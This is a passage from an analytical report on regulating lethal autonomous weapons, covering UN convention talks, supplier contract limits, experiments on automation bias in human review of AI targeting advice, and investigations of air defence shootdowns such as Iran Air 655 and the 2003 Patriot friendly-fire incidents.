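Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

Votes in the UN General Assembly were more lopsided still. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, calling on the convention's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a text that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. Far fewer states had asked for binding rules in Geneva,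 which suggests that some were willing to vote for an "instrument" without committing themselves to a treaty. Neither vote could force the outcome, because the convention's members also decide by consensus.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November to early on 21 November 2026. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked it for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Anews reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that the conference instead agreed on two more years of work.

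Over those two years the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most states wanted a binding agreement, while the US and Russia opposed one.

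Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument "is still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The mandate does go further than the previous one, since the experts must now produce an instrument rather than just its elements. But the states that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 can still refuse to call the instrument binding in 2028.

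### For and against new law

According to Mako and Al-Thani, US delegates make three arguments against a new standard. The first is that existing law already requires human judgement for distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that a fixed standard could hold back American forces against adversaries who accept no such limits. The third is that humans already remain accountable, from the lawyers who review a weapon to the commander who sets its mission.

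The first argument is stronger than many campaigners allow, because the ICRC derives human control over a weapon's effects from existing law. But the ICRC does not think this general rule is enough. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additional, specific rules, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

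The other rule would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank stays military, whereas a truck that is a military objective only while it carries soldiers could become civilian before the weapon strikes. The rule would guard against this kind of error, but not against misidentification. An army could obey it and still destroy a water tanker that its software misidentified as a rocket carrier, which is military by nature.

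Concern about adversaries is a reason both for and against a treaty. A treaty could bind them as well, and without one they have no commitment to break. But Russia also rejects new restrictions, and outsiders would find it hard to verify a rule on human control, since an update can change what a weapon does without changing how it looks. A state might reasonably fear that it would keep the rule and its enemy would not. This is a reason to work on verification and to begin with limits whose violation would be visible, such as a ban on a whole type of weapon.

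The previous section's difficulties with intent, command responsibility and state immunity give reason to doubt the American view that accountability simply stays with humans. In den Bosch told Reuters, in an interview carried by ThePrint, that some states want new rules to bridge supposed gaps of this kind. Panama argued in Geneva that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if a weapon's operation leads to a war crime. A rule on control would help by giving somebody a defined duty, but it would not by itself make carelessness a crime.

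Russia agrees with the US that existing law is sufficient, and it thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepts that human control is important for complying with the law but wants each state to choose the form of that control. This would let a state choose a standard it already meets. Austria warns that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

China has taken a less definite position. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate welcomed the experts' report, supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the convention, and asked for a mandate acceptable to all. Either a treaty or a declaration would fit that statement, which commits China to little beyond staying in the talks.

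### A supplier's own limits

Companies can also write limits into the contracts under which they sell AI to armed forces. In 2026 this led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, over contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Mako and Al-Thani, the Pentagon resisted the restrictions and insisted on access for "any lawful use". Anthropic's competitor OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon that referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

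A limit written into a contract stays in place until both parties agree to change it. If the contract instead refers to government policy, the Pentagon may be able to change the limit on its own by revising the policy, unless the contract specifies a particular version.

The main argument for suppliers' limits is that a developer has seen its model fail in ways a buyer has not, and may have good reason to think it too unreliable to choose targets. American courts protect military suppliers from liability in most cases, so the developer has little legal incentive to hold back, and a contract may be the only way to make its warning binding. "Lawful" is also a weak standard, because the law sets no minimum for human review and the US opposes a more exact standard.

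One objection to letting suppliers set limits is that a government answers to voters and courts for how it uses force, while a company answers mostly to its owners. A firm that can forbid one use for reasons of conscience could forbid another for commercial or political reasons. Commanders also need to know that a system will be available in an emergency, when a dispute over the meaning of a clause could lead to deaths. Limits are hard to enforce because the supplier may not be able to see how soldiers use its model on a secret network. And if a competitor will sell on easier terms, one company's refusal does more to change who supplies the model than how the military uses it. The US government has unusual power over suppliers because, as Mako and Al-Thani point out, it is both the industry's largest defence customer and its main regulator.

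A supplier's limit is easiest to defend when it reflects what the product can safely do. If the supplier has evidence that a model cannot reliably tell military from civilian vehicles, refusing to sell it for that purpose is ordinary engineering caution, and the supplier can lift the restriction when test results improve. A permanent moral veto over lawful military uses is harder to defend in a democracy, though no company has a duty to sell whatever a government wants to buy.

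Neither contract would clearly have stopped the strike on the tanker, since a human approved it and "any lawful use" covers using the software to look for rocket carriers. A clause requiring the army to test the software on local vehicles and show operators its error rate would have done more to protect the people standing beside the tanker.

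## Experiments and surveys on people who oversee AI recommendations

Requiring the army to show operators the software's error rate would protect the people beside the tanker only if the operators then rejected more of the wrong recommendations. Experiments can test whether people do this. Most participants have been students or members of the public looking at pictures on a screen, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to advice than of how often a trained crew would attack the wrong target.

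### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 10 through, while reviewers who catch 30% let 35 through. If every approval leads to a strike, the first group prevents 25 more mistaken attacks than the second.

The catch rate alone is not enough to judge a reviewer, because anyone can raise it by rejecting more recommendations. Someone who rejected 80% of the list at random would catch about 80% of the errors, but would also reject 760 of the 950 correct recommendations. Of the 200 left, 10 would be wrong, the same 5% as before. The table adds two invented rates for rejecting correct recommendations: 10% for the careful reviewers and 2% for the hurried ones.

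| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct recommendations rejected | Wrong share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Rejects 80% at random | 10 | 760 | 5.0% |
| Careful: catches 80% of errors | 10 | 95 | 1.2% |
| Hurried: catches 30% of errors | 35 | 19 | 3.6% |

The careful reviewers reject 76 more correct recommendations than the hurried ones, or about three for each mistaken attack they prevent. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection. A second look at the vehicle may add only a few minutes, but if the vehicle is a rocket carrier about to fire, rejecting the attack may lead to deaths too.

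Careful review also cannot make up for bad software. In the tanker example, about 79 of the 88 trucks on the list were harmless. Reviewers who recognized 80% of the harmless trucks would still approve strikes on about 16 of them, more than the nine rocket carriers on the list.

### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's. Participants learned to do this by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers they received a second opinion, described as coming from an AI algorithm in some rounds and a human analyst in others, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at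 random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice agrees with a person's first answer about half the time, so if nobody switched after agreement, participants switched in about 46% of disagreements. The 23% includes changes that fixed mistakes as well as changes that introduced them, so it doesn't measure automation bias by itself.

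*What is Human in Judgment?*, which the same two researchers wrote with Laura Resnick Samotin, separates the two. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did the aircraft task. The comparison group was 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to answer correctly, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

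Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rate was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets' advantage is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and they were tested three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more familiar. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice compared with the civilians' 52%. The paper tentatively attributes the advantage to military education. Knowledge of AI alone is an unlikely explanation, because it made no significant difference in the statistical model.

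People deferred to the AI far more often when they had no way to check its recommendations. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it was fallible.

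When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Across all disagreements, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Participants' first answers were right in most of these cases, and because there were only two possible answers, the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with a right one.

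Carelessness does not fully explain why participants changed their answers. They were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, so the robot's disagreement was more likely to prevent a strike than to cause one. Those who changed their answers had also been less sure at first. In the laboratory, they rated their initial confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers. Deferring to a second opinion is reasonable for someone who barely remembers the picture, but the participants wrongly thought the robot was good at the task. The online participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and nobody gave them feedback that could have corrected this.

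Participants became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, even though it agreed at random. If an army treats an operator's confidence as an independent check on the software, it may therefore be counting the software's recommendation twice.

### Time pressure and workload

Researchers studied these problems long before current AI. In the early 2000s, the engineer M. L. Cummings worked on control screens for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy missile that controllers can redirect in flight. Tests of a simple decision aid showed that it could lead to automation bias, and more automation did not always improve the controllers' performance.

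In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues later tested whether people short of time lean on automation to cope with the extra work. Participants planned missile strikes by matching a limited set of missiles to a set of missions. Under time pressure they called on the automation significantly more often, though this does not mean they accepted whatever it proposed. Their way of solving the problem did not change significantly.

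In the nine-country experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer to follow AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds both gave participants three seconds less and showed less of the aircraft, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the shorter time limit. Some of the extra reliance was also sensible, because the hardest pictures completely hid one identifying feature and an adviser might have known something the participant could not see.

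An army can't use these findings to decide how long a review should take, because the difference between 7 and 10 seconds is little help in choosing between one minute and ten. It could find out by giving its own operators different amounts of time with real images and seeing when extra time no longer helps them catch more errors.

The evidence on workload is more limited. In a simulation where one person controlled several drones, operators with little to do worked in much the same way regardless of how much the software helped. Another laboratory experiment compared three aids that automated different amounts of a supervisory task. The aids improved performance and made the work feel lighter, but complacency and automation bias appeared at every level of automation. This is a reason to doubt that reducing automation slightly, such as by offering the tanker operator five vehicles to choose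 from instead of one to approve, would make her much more critical.

### The adviser's reputation and the reviewer's experience

Participants in the aircraft experiments were also told in some rounds that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in others that it was still in testing. Across the nine countries, describing the AI as extensively tested made people about 1.7 percentage points more likely to follow it. The effect appeared mainly among people who already trusted AI more than average.

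Cadets paid more attention than the young civilians to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with an untested one, whether the adviser was human or AI. The young civilians switched about equally often in both cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. That is a sensible habit, but the advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions, so the habit gained them nothing in this experiment. In war, it helps only if the claims about testing are true and apply to local conditions. The tanker operator's 92%, for example, could have come from excellent tests on trucks unlike the local ones.

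Horowitz and Kahn also measured experience with AI, using an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and use. The predicted chance of people switching their answer on AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If soldiers show the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make them more deferential than no introduction.

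The upper end of that curve is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching less is also not always better, so the direction of the switches is more useful to look at. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches in the right direction rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as experience with AI increased.

A machine's good record can also make people worse at checking it. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This could cancel much of the benefit of better software. For example, if an update cut the errors in 1,000 recommendations from 50 to 10, but reviewers relaxed and caught only 30% of them instead of 80%, they would miss seven errors instead of 10. An 80% reduction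 in the software's errors would then reduce mistaken attacks by only 30%.

Explanations are a common remedy for misplaced trust, and Amoroso and Tamburrini made them a condition of meaningful control. The aircraft and robot experiments did not test their effect. According to a review by Romeo and Conti, also cited in the West Point paper, the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A sentence under the 92% figure saying that the vehicle "has the shape of a launcher" might reassure the operator without helping her judge whether the identification is right. A second image would help her check it herself.

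The robot experiment also offers evidence on whether people defer more to articulate machines. Online, some participants interacted with a robot that talked and responded to their choices, while others read its verdict in a text box. They reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that did not look human, and 65.1% with the text box. Conversation raised an already high rate of reversal only slightly. No participant in these experiments had to check target recommendations written by a language model, which could also give plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

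### Good advice that people reject

Reviewers can also rely on a machine too little. In the easier rounds of the aircraft task, *What is Human in Judgment?* classifies 44.4% of cadets' responses and 45.1% of civilians' as "algorithm aversion", meaning failure to follow correct AI advice. Cadets were better than civilians at resisting bad advice, but they failed to follow good advice about as often.

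The figures probably exaggerate the cadets' aversion to AI advice. The paper counts someone as following advice only if they switched to it, and acknowledges that people may keep an answer for reasons other than distrust. The total also seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer, where keeping the answer shows no aversion. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, the design would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them.

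There is better evidence that self-confidence makes people resist advice. In the nine-country experiment, participants who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers to follow AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. This difference is mostly appropriate, since skilled people need less help. It becomes a problem when the machine can detect something they cannot, such as a heat source under a tarpaulin. If an army trains operators only to be suspicious, they could then reject correct recommendations without catching many more wrong ones.

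### Judging before seeing the advice

In both the aircraft and the robot experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. The tanker operator saw the score first and may never have formed an independent view. People who have already committed to an answer are probably harder to sway, so the experiments probably understate how much an operator like her would defer. This is a guess, because none of the experiments compared answering first with seeing the machine's answer first.

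The design also left out errors of omission. Participants always had an aircraft or an image in front of them, so the experiments could not measure how often people notice what the software has failed to flag.

Asking operators to make their own judgment before seeing the software's recommendation would take time. But even if it did not improve their decisions, it would give the army a record of how often they disagreed with the software and, where the army later learned the truth, who had been right. The army could then estimate how often operators catch the software's errors instead of assuming a rate.

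Advice can also influence judgements that cannot be checked against a correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months in a command simulation with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Saving all the civilians meant six million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers meant four million. The cadets chose once on their own, again after the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and a third time after the adviser recommended the one with the fewest civilian deaths.

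After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human changed their minds, almost half of each group. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their minds again after the second recommendation. By the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less protective.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the advice, because no group answered three times without any and the recommendation to protect civilians always came last. That recommendation was also closer to what most cadets had chosen at first. Still, the cadets' task resembles a proportionality judgement more closely than the aircraft task does. Software that presents a strike as "the option with the fewest total deaths" could influence how a commander weighs civilian lives even if every number on the screen is correct, and measuring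 the software's error rate would not reveal that influence.

The cadets' explanations should also concern anyone who investigates strikes. Several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. No more than 8% at either stage said that they were simply following the adviser, and most gave reasons of their own, such as the number of deaths or a soldier's duty to civilians. An operator who tells an investigator why she approved a strike may likewise be sincere but unaware of what influenced her.

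### What the public accepts and what future officers trust

Surveys measure what people approve of, which may differ from how they behave when a machine gives them advice. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed how appropriate the respondents found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7.

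Three of the uses were not directly lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The lethal ones were identifying potential targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

In every country, people on average preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones, and the gap was widest in Europe. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the human role shrank, and the fully autonomous system had the least support in every country. Even so, the United Kingdom was the only country where the average for that system, 3.89, fell below the middle of the scale. The question described a defensive weapon, so an offensive one might have had less support.

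Support for military AI was more closely related to general attitudes to AI than to moral principle. People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military use, and those who favoured military force were somewhat more likely to. The belief that machines should never decide over life and death was almost unrelated to support for the six uses overall, though it predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared that an enemy would have it too, but Jungherr and colleagues cannot tell from a single survey whether that is the reason.

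Governments should be careful about reading these answers as approval of decision support in its current form. Respondents to the question about air-strike targets were not told how long a human would look at each target or what else that person would see. They may have imagined an analyst studying a map, and might have answered differently if asked about an operator with a list and 60 seconds.

More of the West Point cadets than of the young civilians saw many beneficial uses for AI, but more also considered it dangerous. Civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. Among cadets, more disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points. Paul Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow have also surveyed US cadets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, their research shows that some military groups trust AI in theory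 but hold conservative views about its use and oversight.

Neither the nine-country survey nor the West Point questionnaire included a question about who should answer for a mistaken strike. This omission matters because an operator who believes the commander or the manufacturer is responsible may check the AI's recommendations less carefully than one who believes she is responsible herself. Cadets' general wariness of AI does not show who they think is responsible.

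### Students and trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that the public was a fair substitute for the military in their task, because they saw no reason to expect people who do such work to perform differently. Their later comparison with the cadets weakens that argument, since the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public had. The cadets were students of about 22, and experienced operators may differ from the cadets as much as the cadets differed from civilians. Johnson's *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (2023) draws mostly on civilian research because there are few unclassified studies of soldiers working with machines.

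Civilian experiments are most useful for showing what pushes people towards a machine's answer. In the robot experiment, the robot agreed or disagreed at random, so the researchers can be confident that its opinion changed people's answers and confidence. There is little reason to think soldiers are immune. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

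The percentages would probably differ in real operations, but it is unclear whether they would be higher or lower. A trained crew knows what a rocket carrier looks like, may have a second sensor and can ask a colleague, all of which could help it catch bad advice. But the cadets spent about 12 minutes on the survey, while an operator may work through a list for hours. The experimental advice was also wrong half the time, which gave attentive participants a chance to become suspicious. An operator whose software is right 95% of the time usually sees many good recommendations before a bad one. She may also have a superior waiting for her to finish.

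No laboratory can reproduce what is at stake for someone overseeing AI in a real military operation. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to model real military procedures. Their participants said they took the simulated killing seriously, but they all knew a mistake would not kill anyone.

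## Investigations of air defence accidents

Air defence crews have made decisions with lives at stake, a condition that laboratory experiments cannot reproduce. For decades they have supervised weapons that can find, classify and attack a target by themselves, and several times they have shot down airliners or their own side's aircraft. Official investigations of these accidents describe in detail what the crews saw, what they believed and how long they had to decide.

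An air defence radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". Software compares the track's speed, height and path with those of known threats. The system also sends a radio signal called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. One kind of code is encrypted, while another is open to any aircraft. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not reply, and nor does a missile.

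*Patriot Wars*, by the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017), describes the two modes of the US Army's Patriot missile system. In semi-automatic mode, the crew check the software's classification against other information, and the system fires only if they authorise it. In automatic mode, it fires unless they stop it. Engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is more likely. The Army therefore advised against automatic mode when it introduced Patriot in 1984, but later relied on that mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle every step.

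### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team could reconstruct events second by second from the tapes of Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system.

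The radar picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles. A crew member labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as a standing order required for all tracks from Iran. The identification supervisor then saw a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. He had selected the airliner's track, but his readout kept collecting replies from the area over the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He reported a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the crew went on treating the airliner as a fighter.

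Rogers learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had permission to attack at 20 miles but held off, partly because the aircraft was giving off no military radar signals. It did not answer radio warnings. In the last half minute before his decision, a petty officer reported that it was descending towards the ship. The account that the Vincennes sent to its superiors later that day differs from the ship's own data:

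| | The ship's account afterwards | The ship's data just before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | About 12,400 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Military code | 1100, which Iranian F-14s used | None |
| Code open to any aircraft | 6675 | 6760 |

The large screen could not show altitude, but some of the operators' consoles could, and the officer who advised Rogers on air threats had one in front of him. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, wrote that a quick look at it would have shown the officer that the aircraft was climbing. The officer told investigators he had no reason to doubt the men who reported that it was descending.

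Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Fogarty found no negligence by the crew and concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. If Rogers had relied on its data alone, he might not have fired. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the main responsibility on Iran for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it was decisive.

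Senior Navy officers had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, so a finding that cleared the system suited them. The tapes do support them that the data was accurate. But the fact that Aegis "worked as designed" does not mean the design was good. It left altitude off the captain's main screen, and Crowe himself recommended that engineers look at adding it.

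The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody faced disciplinary action. In a memo attached to the U.S. Department of Defense report, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told Crist's command to withdraw an administrative censure. Investigators could recover which buttons junior operators had pressed, but not what Rogers and his two closest advisers had done at their own consoles.

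Without the tapes, the public might still believe the first official account. Crowe initially said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists both claims among the points that Fogarty's report contradicted. Several sailors also sincerely remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but the airliner had climbed past that height well before the launch and fell back through it only after the missiles hit.

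### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system mistook a British Tornado returning to base for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The symbol on their screen showed it coming straight at them, and they trusted it. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot and navigator.

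The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types in use worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, probably because of a power fault that did not trigger a cockpit warning.

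The crew had about one minute to decide and could check very little. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not have a full picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the unencrypted IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used, though a transponder without power could not have answered those either. Waiting would have been their best check, because the investigators believed the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

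The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the software's criteria and the routes planners had chosen for returning aircraft. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The crew had followed their rules, and the published summary does not name the people who wrote those rules or set the criteria.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any further launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

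On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. A Patriot missile of this type switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. This one found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to his aircraft carrier.

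The director could have asked which mode the batteries were in, though the threat of a ballistic missile left him little time. He could also have stopped the battery's missile in flight. An Army board found that he had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this unfair and a case of hindsight bias. The director may deserve some blame for not knowing how his batteries would respond to his order. But commanders had created an arrangement in which an order to get ready could make a battery fire, depending on a setting at another site, and the board recommended reprimanding the last person to give an order. This pattern fits Elish's concept of a "moral crumple zone".

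### Why supervising is harder than operating

Neither accident surprised Hawley, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory and had warned in a 1992 paper about the dangers of automating air defence. In 2004 the head of the Army's air defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked the laboratory to investigate. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Vane worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". He wanted to know how to keep a crew alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom before one minute of panic.

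Hawley argues that supervising an automated weapon is harder than operating one by hand. A manual operator always knows roughly what is going on, while a supervisor has less to do but more indicators to watch, and for hours nothing unusual happens. When something does, she notices it late and has to work out the situation before she can judge whether to intervene. She also has to know how the software reaches its conclusions to recognise a wrong one, yet automation gives her less practice.

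Supervisors therefore need more expertise than operators, but the Army assumed the opposite. Confident after the 1991 Gulf War, it assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and gave them less training. The crews learned drills and trusted the system without learning where it tended to go wrong. Hawley concludes that a supervised weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

His 1992 warning makes this explanation more credible than one produced after the event, although it also gave him a stake in being proved right. The British inquiry independently supports him on trust and training. It found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little preparation for recognising false alarms. The evidence on vigilance is weaker. The crew noticed the symbol in time and acted on it, and the tactical director was busy giving orders. More alert people with the same information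 and training might have done the same.

The Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong, and it teaches trainees to question the system's classifications. When Hawley wrote in 2017, similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script, and he wanted longer and more demanding training. The Air Force had responded more drastically in 2003, taking away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries did not fire again in that war. The restriction protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile could easily have landed before anyone got permission to shoot at it, and Hawley writes that it was lucky no more came.

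### Whether control has become meaningless

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) treats such accidents as signs of a wider change. It catalogues the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems and examines four cases of failure in detail: Iran Air 655, the Patriot accidents, the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and the Ukrainian airliner shot down over Iran in 2020.

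Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in some targeting decisions, in two senses. First, operators cannot deliberate, because the systems are too fast, the tasks too complex and the demands on operators too great. Second, control has come to mean less over time, because armed forces have handed more tasks to machines and accepted the smaller human role as normal without openly debating it, as Bode also argues in her later work. To keep control meaningful, Bode and Watts would require operators to understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it is weak, and to be able to question its choice.

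The Tornado case fits this analysis closely. The Patriot crew had a vague threat category, a poor view of the airspace and one minute to decide. The Vincennes case fits only the point about overload. Its crew handled the identification, issued the warnings and turned the firing key themselves, so they still had the tasks that machines are supposed to have taken over.

Bode and Watts's method also limits what they can conclude. A catalogue of features shows what a system can do, but not how crews use it. They chose the four cases because each ended in disaster, so the cases may not be typical of how the 89 or more armed forces with air defence systems use them. Their claim that control fails in some situations is well supported, but their claim that armed forces have accepted this as normal is less so, since the Air Force responded to the Patriot accidents by taking control away from the crews.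 Bode and Watts acknowledge that such failures led to tactical changes, but argue that nobody reconsidered the trend towards more automation.

Accident reports are good evidence of how accidents can happen. A single case proves that a readout can pick up a signal from the wrong aircraft, or that an order to prepare can lead to a missile launch. Engineers can fix such faults without knowing how common they are.

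Accident investigations are poor evidence of how often accidents happen. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the true share of mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%, even if the engagements were independent of each other. The 18% also does not measure the danger to a friendly pilot, because it leaves out every aircraft that the batteries tracked and did not attack. If they had tracked 20,000 friendly flights (an invented number), the two losses would mean a risk of one in 10,000 per flight. The record also omits most near misses. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, but no aircraft was lost, so there was no accident to investigate.

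### Better machines or better crews

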